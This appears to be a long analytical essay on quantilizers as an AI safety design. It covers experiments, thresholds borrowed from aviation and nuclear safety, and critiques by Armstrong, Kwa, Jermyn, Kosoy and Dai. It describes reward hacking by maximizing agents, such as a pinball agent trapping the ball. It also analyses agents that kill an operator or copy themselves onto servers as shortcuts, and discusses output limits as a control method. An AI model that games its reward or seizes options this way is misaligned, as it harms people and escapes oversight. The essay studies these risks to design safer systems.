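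Incentives probably explain much of the difference between trading and driving. Most drivers gain only a few minutes from speeding, while a trader's pay may depend directly on reported profit, so the people most willing to cheat already aim at U. In the comments on Carey's February 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, a reader considered teachers paid according to their students' test scores. If the bonus requires only a passing mark, good teachers who care about real learning can earn it without teaching to the test, while weak teachers will game the test. Someone replied that all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can. The highest scores would then be poor evidence of good teaching, and people's behavior would already contain the failure that quantilizing is meant to limit.

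### What happened in three games

Carey's 2019 test, described earlier, used three simulated tasks in which the stated goal differed from the true one:

| Task | Stated goal (U) | True goal | Recorded human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Be as far to the right as possible at each step | Get out of the valley in as few steps as possible | 901 |
| Hopper | Lean forward at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
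| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Players already knew the bumper exploit, in which a player who keeps nudging the table can bounce the ball there forever. The pinball games came from a public collection of human play. Carey and a student volunteer played the Hopper games in about four hours.

For each task, Carey trained neural networks to imitate either all of the games or only the top fraction q ranked by U, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. He compared them with agents that learned by trial and error to maximize U. In all three tasks, these agents got high scores on U and low true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

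The quantilizers' U rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation on the true goal only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Carey is more favorable in the abstract, reporting that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

Selection can help, as it did in Hopper. Among the human games, leaning forward went together with hopping well, so the games that ranked highest by U were also better by the true measure. A maximizer could cheat by leaning until the robot fell, but people who scored well didn't typically do this. Harmful behavior ranked high by U only outside the range of human behavior, and sampling from human play kept the agent inside that range.

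The results for small q are hard to interpret because so few games were left. The best 1 percent was 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and only 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball may play badly for reasons unrelated to hidden harm. So these experiments provide little evidence about how a quantilizer with the true human distribution would do at q = 0.01. Carey wrote in *When to use quantilization* that it was still an open question whether realistic tasks meet the theorem's assumptions, and that answering it would mainly take experiments.

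### Too lenient or too strict

Lowering q raises the multiplier when the actions the quantilizer keeps are more harmful than those it newly discards. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described how this can go right or wrong by imagining a graph of every plan's score against its hidden cost.

In the best case for a quantilizer, most plans have mediocre scores and do little harm, a smaller share score well and also do little harm, and a tiny share have the highest scores and do great harm. For example, out of every million plans, 990,000 might be mediocre, 9,990 good, and 10 disastrous.

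| q | Plans kept | Mediocre | Good | Disastrous | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Certain |

At q = 0.1 the agent is fairly safe but usually mediocre. At q = 0.01 it almost always picks a good plan, and at q = 0.00001 it always picks a disaster. In every row, all the harm is in the top q, so the multiplier is the full 1/q. The theorem's worst case therefore occurs even in the situation that suits quantilizers best. The design works at q = 0.01 only because people choose the disastrous plans so rarely.

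In another of Armstrong's pictures, the only way to score highly is to do great harm. No cutoff helps, because there are no good plans in the middle. Because the problem is the goal itself, any agent that selects hard for it will do harm, whether or not it is a quantilizer.

Armstrong also considered a rule that keeps every plan whose score is within some percentage of the best score. This rule is less likely to let in mediocre plans and more likely to keep only harmful ones. If the disastrous plans score 100, the good ones 80 and the mediocre ones 50, an agent that keeps everything within 10 percent of the best score draws only from the ten disastrous plans. The rule doesn't fix what fraction of human behavior it keeps, so no limit like 1/q applies.

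A more promising suggestion was to make sure that some safe plan can reach the top score. If the task is to make paperclips, the designers could cap U at one paperclip and give the agent some steel and the machinery to melt and stretch it. Many harmless plans would then earn the maximum, and no harmful plan could outrank them.

In the example above, a cap at 80 would make the good and disastrous plans tie. If the quantilizer divides its probability among tied plans in proportion to γ, the chance of disaster never exceeds 1 in 1,000, however small q becomes. If it orders tied plans arbitrarily, it could still rank the disastrous ones first.

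### Shortcuts and long tasks

The overlap can also grow because a task gets harder. Thomas Kwa built a small model of this in *The murderous shortcut* (2024). An agent has to build a tower by placing one toy brick at each of N steps while a human operator watches. Under its base distribution, at each step the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4 and a wobbly one with probability 1/4. With probability p, set at 10^−20, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing, and the tower fails. Kwa then keeps only the runs that succeed, as a quantilizer would if q equaled the chance of success.

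If wobbly bricks are good enough, killing the operator brings almost no advantage. The chance that a successful run contains no killing is 1/(1 + 2p)^N, and a killing becomes likely only once N reaches about 10^20.

Now suppose the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. While the operator is alive, only normal bricks work, and each step succeeds with probability 1/4. Once the operator is dead, both kinds work, and each step succeeds with probability of about 1/2. Every remaining step therefore doubles the advantage of having killed. Adding up the runs in which the first killing comes at step 1, step 2 and so on gives

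odds of a killing = 4p × ((2 + 4p)^N − 1)/(1 + 4p) ≈ 4p × 2^N.

| Bricks (N) | Chance that a successful run includes a killing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0045% |
| 60 | 4.4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

The agent goes from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly lethal between 50 and 75 bricks. Lowering p helps very little, because making the killing a thousand times rarer raises that range by only ten bricks. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, Kwa calculates that p would have to be about 2^−1000. He found similar results when the agent could kill only on the first turn, and when the task was a maze in which killing opened a shortcut that halved the distance.

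The base distribution in this model, however, rarely builds successfully. It finishes a 75-brick tower without killing anyone about once in 10^45 tries, so keeping only the successes means an extremely small q. People are usually much better at the tasks they take on. Suppose a competent worker places a normal brick 99 percent of the time and a wobbly one almost all the rest, with the same tiny chance of pressing the button. This worker finishes 75 bricks without killing anyone 47 percent of the time, and the chance that a successful run includes a killing is about 1 in 10^18. A successful run is more likely than not to include a killing only beyond about 4,100 bricks, when the worker's chance of finishing without killing anyone is about 1 in 10^18.

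Selecting for success favors harmful shortcuts once honest success has become rarer than dishonest success. For a competent person, that happens only on tasks far beyond their normal ability, so length alone doesn't cause it.

Kwa called the model interesting rather than directly concerning, since it leaves out human oversight and the agent's own goals, among other things. But he expects something similar for real actions that widen an agent's options, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers. The nearest human equivalents are probably acts like stealing a password or bribing an official, which make every later step easier. People surely do such things more often than once in 10^20 decisions. If the competent worker took such a shortcut once in a million steps, most successful runs would involve one after about 920 steps. At that length, the worker could still succeed honestly once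 in 10,000 tries.

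## How small can q be for safety, and how small must it be to be useful?

A smaller q gives better results by the quantilizer's stated goal but allows more hidden harm. The designer therefore needs a q large enough to keep that harm acceptable and small enough to make the quantilizer useful. No such q exists if the smallest acceptable value is above the largest useful one.

### The smallest safe q

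Let the tolerance τ (tau) be the largest expected hidden cost per decision that the people affected would accept. The cost bound guarantees an expected hidden cost of at most k/q, where k is the human baseline cost. This stays within the tolerance when

q ≥ k/τ.

Suppose again that 3 in a million human plans are disastrous. If people would accept 3 disasters in 10,000 decisions, q can be as small as 0.01. If they would accept only 3 in 100,000, q can't go below 0.1. If they would accept only 1 in a million, q would have to be at least 3, but it can't exceed 1. Even an agent that imitated humans exactly would then be too dangerous.

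The safety margin is τ/k, the harm people would accept divided by the harm a human causes. A quantilizer may use up all of it. If people insist that a machine be at least as safe as the person it replaces, τ equals k and the theorem guarantees this only for imitation (q = 1). Justifying a smaller q would then require evidence that the actual harm multiplier is below 1/q, such as the estimates for fast drivers.

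The margin also depends on which hidden harms the designer counts. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small events can have large, distant consequences, and counting all the harmful ones would make k enormous. The rest of this section counts only harms that someone could reasonably trace to the decision.

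### What engineers accept

Regulators have set values of τ for other dangerous machines. *AC 25.1309-1B*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for makers of large airplanes, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that could kill a small number of passengers is allowed about once in 10 million hours, and one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, about once in a billion.

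The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an airplane's systems combined. If a large airplane has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can happen at most once in a billion hours to meet that goal.

The deliberate crashes by airline pilots discussed earlier happened about once per 70 million flights, or about 7 times per billion hours if the average flight lasts two hours. The standard applies to airplane systems rather than human pilots, but it would presumably apply to a quantilizer flying the plane. If deliberate crashes count as a single kind of failure, they would exceed the limit sevenfold even if the quantilizer only imitated pilots (q = 1). If the designers could use the whole allowance of 100 accidents per billion hours for this one danger, q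 could be as small as 0.07.

IEC 61508, an international standard, defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the rate of dangerous failures allowed at each level for systems that work continuously. At the world's homicide rate, the average person kills about 5.8 people per billion hours, including time asleep. The table shows where the quantilizer's ceiling would fall if it made decisions at a person's pace.

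| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Ceiling on killings per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 to 10 | 5.8 at q = 1 |
| 3 | 10 to 100 | 58 at q = 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 580 at q = 0.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 5,800 at q = 0.001 |

Each tenfold cut in q lowers the quantilizer by one safety level. The comparison favors the quantilizer, because a dangerous failure means only that a safety system has stopped working, which hurts someone only if they need the system at that moment. People also start close to the lowest failure rate that engineers think they can demonstrate. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the lowest rate that anyone can claim for such a system at one failure per billion hours.

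*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects safety thresholds from many industries. It lists the US goals for reactors as at most one core damage accident per 10,000 years and one large release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. France's goals are ten times stricter for core damage and a hundred times stricter for a large release. If human operators' unrecorded bad habits alone would damage a core once in 100,000 years, a quantilizer in their place could have q as low as 0.1 under the US core damage goal. Under the French goal it would need q = 1, which means it could only imitate the operators.

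The US figures come from the principle that a plant should add less than 0.1 percent to the background risk of death. That principle could apply elsewhere. For homicide, it would allow machines to add one killing for every thousand that people commit. With one agent for every 100,000 people, each agent could be 100 times as dangerous as a person, so q could be 0.01. With one agent for every 1,000 people, each agent could be no more dangerous than a person, so q would have to be 1, which means the agent only imitates people.

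### Adding a safety system

A safety system reduces risk, whereas a quantilizer may increase it by a factor of up to 1/q. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the safety standard IEC 61508, gives an example of a hazard that would kill someone about once in 10 years (IEC, 2022). A protective system that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to once in 800 years. A quantilizer with q = 0.0125 could raise the risk by the same factor and undo the improvement. Designers might therefore hope to run a quantilizer with q = 0.01 behind a safety system that cuts risk by a factor of 100.

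This works for harms that the designers have identified. Engineers list the hazards, then decide what a safety system must do and how reliable it must be, so the system may not protect against a hazard they left out. Ordinary machines have this problem too. In a British study of 34 control-system incidents that IEC cites, the specification was the primary cause of 44 percent. The cost bound is most valuable for harms that nobody specified, and a safety system built to a specification can't restore the margin for those harms.

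### Should AI have a stricter limit?

Zamalloa-Chion argues that we should tolerate considerably less risk of human extinction from AI than of a skyscraper collapsing, because humanity would get no second chance. He complains that many people are comfortable with probabilities of extinction far above those that regulators allow for the death of one person. He doesn't propose a number. He worries that a numerical requirement would lead AI companies to produce clever arguments that their risk is only one in ten billion, and he prefers the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

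That worry applies to quantilizers because a designer who needs q = 0.01 and has a fixed τ has a strong incentive to find a low k, and the evidence on rare catastrophes is weak enough to allow one. The FAA takes a similar precaution by treating numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. It says a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

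The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely this is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. If one bad draw from γ can cause a catastrophe without anything else going wrong, the quantilizer breaks this rule at every q, even q = 1. Meeting the rule would require an independent barrier between the draw and the disaster, such as a person who has to approve the plan. The rule exempts failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen. A catastrophe caused by the choice of a sandwich would usually qualify for this exemption, but one caused by work with viruses usually would not.

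### When a loss is irreversible

A plan that is certain to kill 8 people has the same expected cost as one with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion. Many people would consider the second much worse, since it could prevent all future generations and leave nobody to recover. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, writes that expected loss is not enough to guide a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. She adds that an AI system used in such decisions must reflect the risk attitude of the person it serves.

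The theorem allows for this because it holds for any non-negative cost. Designers who think extinction is a thousand times worse than 8 billion separate deaths can give it that cost. Doing so raises both k and the smallest safe q, but the factor stays at 1/q.

They could also set a separate tolerance for each kind of harm, as aviation regulators do. If humans cause harm i with probability pᵢ per decision and people accept it with probability τᵢ, the condition is

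q ≥ pᵢ/τᵢ for every i.

The smallest safe q therefore depends on the kind of harm with the smallest margin. Suppose people accept a quantilizer that causes a death in one of every 10 million decisions and a global catastrophe in one of every trillion. Humans kill about 1.4 times per billion decisions, so q can be as small as 0.014 without exceeding the limit on deaths. To justify even q = 0.1 for catastrophes, the designer has to know that humans cause them less than once in 10 trillion decisions. By the rule of three, that takes a record of 30 trillion relevant decisions without a catastrophe. Nobody has such a record for the human decisions that a quantilizer in a virus laboratory would imitate.

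Expected cost is an adequate measure if the designers weight the harms properly. But if they give irreversible harm the weight it deserves, k depends almost entirely on events that nobody has observed.

### What a smaller q gains

The benefit of a small q depends on how much human performance varies. If the scores of human plans follow a bell curve, the plans in the top q average φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The table applies this to a delivery round that takes 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

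| q | Average of the top q, in standard deviations above the mean | Delivery round, minutes | Heavy-tailed value, relative to the human average | Ceiling on harm, relative to the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 92 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 82 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 73 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 66 | 32 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 4.95 | 51 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

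With a bell curve, going from imitation to q = 0.1 saves 18 minutes, and going on to q = 0.01 saves only another 9. Stopping at q = 0.1 therefore gives about two-thirds of the improvement available at q = 0.01, with a ceiling on harm one-tenth as high.

Selection helps much more when a few plans are worth far more than the rest, as with investments in new companies or scientific ideas. The fourth column assumes that the chance of a plan being worth more than x is proportional to 1/x². The average value of the top q is then 1/√q times the human average, so a hundredfold cut in q makes the result ten times as valuable. With even heavier tails, the multiple approaches 1/q. It can't exceed 1/q if values are never negative, because the top q can't contain more than the total value of all the plans.

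These are gains in U, which is only a proxy. A designer who lowers q sees the scores improve but may see no sign of the growing risk. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

### When the gain is worth the risk

If U and the hidden cost share a unit, we can weigh one against the other. Of Carey's guarantees for quantilizing and for imitation, the one for quantilizing is better when

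gain in expected U > k(1/q − 1).

If every action scores the same, the agent gains nothing by choosing among them and should imitate humans. If humans do no hidden harm, k is zero and the agent may as well take the highest-scoring action in γ. If neither guarantee beats doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

Between these extremes, the designer can find the best q by discarding the lowest-scoring remaining actions as long as they score below the current guarantee. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best q is 0.1 when k is about 1/21 of a standard deviation of U, 0.01 when k is about 1/300 of a standard deviation, and one in a million when k is about one five-millionth.

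Driving shows how hard it is to choose a q that is both safe and useful. The expected loss of life from crashes on a 10-mile trip was about 2.3 minutes. Suppose that ways of making the trip differ in time with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, that U counts only the time saved, and that a minute of driving matters as much as a minute of life. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer saves 5.3 minutes but could add up to 21 minutes of expected loss. The guaranteed net gain is largest at q = 0.73, where the quantilizer saves 1.4 minutes and adds at most 0.9 minutes of expected loss, a net gain of at least half a minute per trip.

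The expected loss could be well below the theorem's worst case. With the multiplier of 2.4 estimated earlier from Norwegian speeds, q = 0.1 would add only about 3.2 minutes of expected loss and would be worth it on these assumptions. But a designer who chose q this way would be relying on a traffic study rather than the theorem.

### More power, more danger

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much to the human distribution it starts from. An agent that draws one action from that distribution and takes it is about as safe as a random good person, but also about as unlikely as that person to solve a hard problem like quantum chemistry. To make the agent more capable, the designer has to lower q, which leads it to do things that people rarely do. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that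 it is more powerful.

Part of this argument concerns language models trained on human text. If a developer samples from one often enough, one of the samples may imitate a deceptive AI. A system that sampled from the true distribution of human behavior wouldn't have that problem, but it could still draw the behavior of an exceptionally capable person, or of an ordinary person on the best day of their life, and nobody has much evidence about how safe such people are.

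Jermyn's conclusion understates how much the guarantee weakens as q shrinks. With a bell curve, cutting q from 0.1 to one in a million less than triples the gain but makes the ceiling on harm 100,000 times as high. The conclusion overstates the actual danger if harm is unrelated to score, because a smaller q then brings better results with no extra harm. A designer usually can't tell whether harm is related to score, and the guarantee was supposed to make it unnecessary to know.

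Taylor hoped to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional cost. MIRI describes a variant called targeted impact that might allow this, because the designer requires low impact only within some restricted domain. The algorithm seemed to Jermyn to be the same as ordinary quantilizing, and he asked readers to explain the difference.

Jermyn's other objection is the amount of computing power that sampling requires. Finding a plan in the top q by sampling takes about 1/q draws and supplies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A thousand draws give about 10 bits, and a million give about 20. Jermyn thinks a developer would probably do better to spend the computing power on a larger model. A commenter suggested avoiding most of this computation by doing the selection once and then training a second model on the selected plans. But the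 second model would only approximate the selected distribution, so the theorem wouldn't cover its mistakes.

### An optimizer with twenty bits

The same count of bits has led to the harsher criticism that a quantilizer is little more than a perfect optimizer with a very short output. Suppose an all-knowing adviser wants to maximize U but may send only 20 bits, and shares with the listener a numbered list of a million plans drawn at random from γ. On average, one plan on the list is in the top millionth, and 20 bits are enough to give its number. With a few more bits, the list can be several times longer and is very likely to contain such a plan. The adviser can therefore do about as well, measured by U, as a quantilizer with q of one in a million.

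The converse also holds if γ gives every n-bit message a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, for some fixed c. The plan that the best message describes then makes up at least that share of γ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ draws only from plans that score at least as well. The two designs therefore match to within a few bits. People who think about controlling AI have long considered limiting a system's output, and many distrust that method. The critic says that if a quantilizer is equivalent to it, they should distrust quantilizers too.

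The equivalence holds for U but not for harm. If the one disastrous plan among the million on the list also has the highest score, the adviser picks it every time it appears. Because the list is random, the chance that the adviser picks the disastrous plan is still limited to about a million times the human rate. This limit doesn't hold if the adviser can choose the list or write a short computer program for the listener to run. A quantilizer based on human actions would run that program at most 1/q times as often as a human would write and run it unprompted.

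The second half of the argument also needs γ to favor short messages, which is natural for a distribution over computer programs but not for human behavior. A program of a few hundred bits that does something terrible might be common among random programs but practically absent from what people type. The criticism is therefore much stronger against a quantilizer with a uniform base than one with a human base. It still gives a useful sense of scale. Even when q is one in a million, the agent is only as selective as someone who gets perfect answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about which human plan to follow.

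### Feats that people almost never achieve

Some proposed uses of powerful AI, such as curing cancer, require something that no human has done. Such a feat is improbable under γ by definition, and the inequality that limits a quantilizer's harm limits its success too. If a human attempt succeeds with probability p, the quantilizer's chance of success is at most p/q. To succeed with probability s, it needs

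q ≤ p/s.

Safety needs q ≥ k/τ. If hidden cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, k is simply the human chance of disaster, and some q satisfies both conditions only if

p/k ≥ s/τ.

The left side is the number of human successes per human disaster. Suppose the designer wants a 50 percent chance of success and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. People must then succeed at the task at least 500,000 times for each time they cause a disaster while trying. This requirement doesn't depend on q, so if people's record is worse, the theorem can't guarantee both targets for any choice of q. The designer would have to show that the harmful plans mostly score badly, which goes beyond the theorem.

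### Modest tasks

Defenders reply that these objections hold quantilizers to the wrong standard. A reader commenting on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't based on human behavior, when the base is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The reader expected the trade-off between safety and filtering to matter less than whether the base is safe to begin with.

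This is a good reply to anyone who would otherwise build a maximizer. If the task is to stack blocks, the top tenth of human plans will do, and the agent's expected cost is at most ten times the human baseline, while a maximizer has no such limit. The argument is less persuasive against imitation. Anyone who has the true human distribution can sample from it directly, so the extra risk of quantilizing is justified only if the agent does noticeably better than a person, on a task where that performance is still within ordinary human reach.

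The table compares the two limits on q for three tasks. The rate for violence comes from the Swedish convictions, and the rate for misconduct is the invented one used earlier. The other figures are guesses, chosen to show rough magnitudes.

| | Answering customers' letters | Managing a client's investments | Finding a cure for a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chance of a good enough result, p | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion |
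| Chance of success wanted, s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest useful q | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000000002 |
| Hidden harm | Violence or threats | Serious misconduct | Global catastrophe |
| Human chance of that harm, k | 0.13 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Tolerance, τ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Smallest safe q | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.001 |

For the letters, any q from 0.013 to 0.1 is both safe and useful. A q of 0.05 would leave room for error on both sides, though other hidden harms, such as careless promises, could narrow the range.

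For the investments, the smallest safe q is 75 times the largest useful q, even with a loose tolerance that allows one act of serious misconduct every 50 years at 2,000 decisions a year. The designer could use q = 0.75, but if plans' scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer's average score would be only 0.42 standard deviations above the human average. A useful quantilizer would need a base of people who commit serious misconduct 1/75 as often, or good evidence that misconduct doesn't raise a plan's score. The example of the fraudulent funds suggests that misconduct often does raise it.

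For the cure, the smallest safe q is 500,000 times the largest useful q, even though the assumed scientists are extremely safe. To close this gap without raising the tolerance, their chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be below 2 in a billion billion. Showing this from a record with no catastrophes would take a hundred times as many decisions as humanity has made since 1945. Researchers could instead divide the search for a cure into thousands of steps that people often do well, and use a moderate q for each. But the agent would then draw thousands of times, and a limit on the harm from each step alone doesn't cover harm from the steps in combination.

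## Do human rates of harm still apply when a machine acts, many times over?

The cost bound covers a single draw, but an agent that answers letters or writes software makes many draws. How fast its harm grows depends on whether the draws are separate or build on one another.

If the tasks are separate and their hidden costs simply add up, N draws have an expected total cost of at most N × k/q. A person who did the same N tasks would cause N × k, so the agent is still at most 1/q times as harmful as the person. But the total can still become unacceptable. Suppose a firm would accept 0.1 expected disasters over a system's whole life, and 3 in a million human decisions are disastrous. The smallest safe q is 0.003 if the system makes 100 decisions and 0.3 if it makes 10,000. After about 33,000 decisions, even a system that only imitates people (q = 1) exceeds the limit. A professional who makes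 2,000 decisions a year would take almost 17 years to make that many, while an agent that makes one a minute would take 23 days.

### Linked decisions

Harm can grow much faster when each decision affects the next. Suppose a bookkeeper's job has six steps, and at each step one bookkeeper in ten would do something irregular that makes the next irregularity possible. The first five irregularities are harmless, and the sixth is theft. If the choices are independent, one bookkeeper in a million commits all six irregularities.

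Suppose the irregular choice ranks highest at every step. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 makes that choice every time, so the theft is a million times as likely as it was for a person. An agent that ranks complete plans for all six steps and quantilizes once has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing. In general, a sequence of T actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely if the agent quantilizes every step, but only 1/q times as likely if it quantilizes the whole policy. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

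Quantilizing every step also achieves more, so the comparison should account for the gain. The table assumes a plan's score is the sum of six independent step scores, each following the same bell curve.

| Method | q | Largest factor for any sequence | Average gain, in standard deviations of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilize the whole plan | 0.1 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Quantilize every step | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10.5 |
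| Quantilize every step | 0.68 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Quantilize the whole plan | 1 in 44,000 | 44,000 | 10.5 |

Choosing a whole plan gives a lower ceiling on harm for any given gain. The second and fourth rows have the same gain, but the ceiling is about 23 times lower for the whole plan.

Choosing whole plans achieves little over long periods, because good and bad luck average out. If a year's work consists of 36,500 independent decisions, the best tenth of year-long plans beats the average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decision. The gain would be larger if some people were consistently more skilled than others, since the best tenth would then contain mostly their plans.

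### Why the factor compounds

By step t, the agent may be up to (1/q)^(t−1) times as likely as a person to have reached a given situation. Once there, it's up to 1/q times as likely to take a given action. If kₜ is the average hidden cost of what people do at step t, then

expected hidden cost of step t ≤ kₜ/q^t.

The factor of 1/q doesn't compound across steps if people are safe in every situation the agent can reach, not just on average across situations. If the average hidden cost of the next human action is at most k in each of those situations, then each quantilized step has an average cost of at most k/q, and T steps have an average total cost of at most Tk/q.

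The bookkeepers fail this condition. The probability of theft at the sixth step is one in a million averaged over all bookkeepers, but one in ten among those who have already made five irregular choices. A designer who measured only the average would miss the higher risk, because so few bookkeepers reach that point.

### Kosoy's quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, found a way to limit the compounded factor directly. She uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of several states and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. Each state has a specified reward R and an unknown penalty P that is never negative. The designers know only η (eta), the average penalty under the human policy.

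What matters in this model is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, with later moments usually counting for less. An adversary who could choose the penalties would put them all on the state whose share has risen most compared with the human's. The guaranteed performance is therefore

expected R − η × (largest ratio of the agent's share to the human's).

This has the same form as the single-decision guarantee of expected U minus k/q, with η in place of k and the largest ratio in place of 1/q. Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this guarantee *quantilal*. If bookkeepers who steal make up a millionth of the human total, a policy that always steals has a ratio of a million, so its guarantee is expected U minus a million times η. A policy that enters a state no human reaches has no guarantee, so a quantilal policy avoids such states.

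Under a quantilal policy, as under an ordinary optimal one, the agent needs to know only the current state and the time, not how it got there. If each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before, it doesn't need to know the time either. But unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may require the agent to choose at random. There is also no simple recipe like drawing from the top tenth, because the agent may have to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't freely choose how much time it spends in each.

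Finding such a policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find an exact one in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

This approach is difficult to apply because the number of states can grow very large. The penalty can depend only on the state, so if a harm depends on how the agent got there, the states have to record the history. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible histories after six steps and 10^20 after twenty. The designers must also know how the world responds to each action. Kosoy left unknown environments, continuous states and partially observable states for later work. The guarantee is much better than the compounded one, but it applies to a world far simpler than an office.

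### Short intervals judged by a person

Kosoy has also proposed a system that works in short intervals, with the user's behavior as the base distribution. In each interval, the system aims for a high chance of eventual success, as the user would estimate it at the end of the interval. In chess, the system would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Doing this throughout the game should produce much better play than the user's, though worse than an unrestricted chess program's. If the user would corrupt those estimates with probability ε in an interval, the system does so with probability at most ε/q. Kosoy used quantilizing only to prove that a strategy with this protection exists, and the proposed system could use a better one.

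A commenter objected that the bounds get much worse when an AI quantilizes repeatedly. If the AI evaluates actions much better than people do and strongly prefers some strange outcome, such as turning off the stars, it could bring that outcome about through a series of actions that each look human. Kosoy replied that the system optimizes each interval only for the user's evaluation at the end of that interval, rather than setting a long-term goal and planning toward it. The commenter accepted this but noted that this approach relies heavily on the user's estimates.

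Kosoy's reply answers the objection about the stars, since no hidden long-term aim connects the intervals, but it doesn't remove the compounding in general. If the user overrates a certain kind of position, each interval may move further toward such positions, and the sequence can still become (1/q)^T times as likely. The commenter had suspected this would happen in chess, where people may misjudge many of the moves that are best by both human and computer standards.

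If the user's chance of causing corruption is at most ε in every interval, whatever happened before, the quantilizer's risk grows at most in proportion to the number of intervals. With ε at one in a million and q = 0.01, the chance of corruption over 1,000 intervals is at most 10 percent. But the user has to remain that reliable even in situations they would almost never have reached alone.

### People in unfamiliar situations

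Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, doubts that people are reliable in this way. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai once compared human failures to software bugs that appear in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning led Dai to think that people may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and badly all around it. Even AI systems that try to help could push people out of that region. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai warns that people might gain new powers or face unfamiliar circumstances faster than their moral judgment can adapt.

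The wiki page *Human safety problem* tentatively extends the comparison. It compares the failure of AI systems on new inputs to evolutionary mismatch, in which traits that suited our ancestors work badly in modern life. It also compares AI systems' exploitation of their reward signal to drug addiction.

One researcher replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions no longer apply. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other but pointed out that both may be wrong in the same direction. This check often protects people from manipulation by other people, though it can fail, as with cults and Nazism. Dai thought it would probably fail against much stronger optimization.

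Another reader thought that reasoning was the dangerous part. A grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, while a person feels intuitively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered with a case where intuition gives no guidance. If a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious, is it acceptable to shut the game down, and does it matter whether the player saves it first? Keeping the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

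A third researcher accepted that some inputs make people behave badly but thought the remedies would differ a lot from those for machine-learning systems. So the disagreement is mostly about how large the safe region is. The success of explicit reasoning is evidence that the region is fairly large. City dwellers, surgeons and pilots all live or work in conditions our ancestors never met, and they rarely do serious harm. But people moved into these conditions gradually and wrote rules after things went wrong, whereas a quantilizer based on what people would do in a new situation draws on their first attempts.

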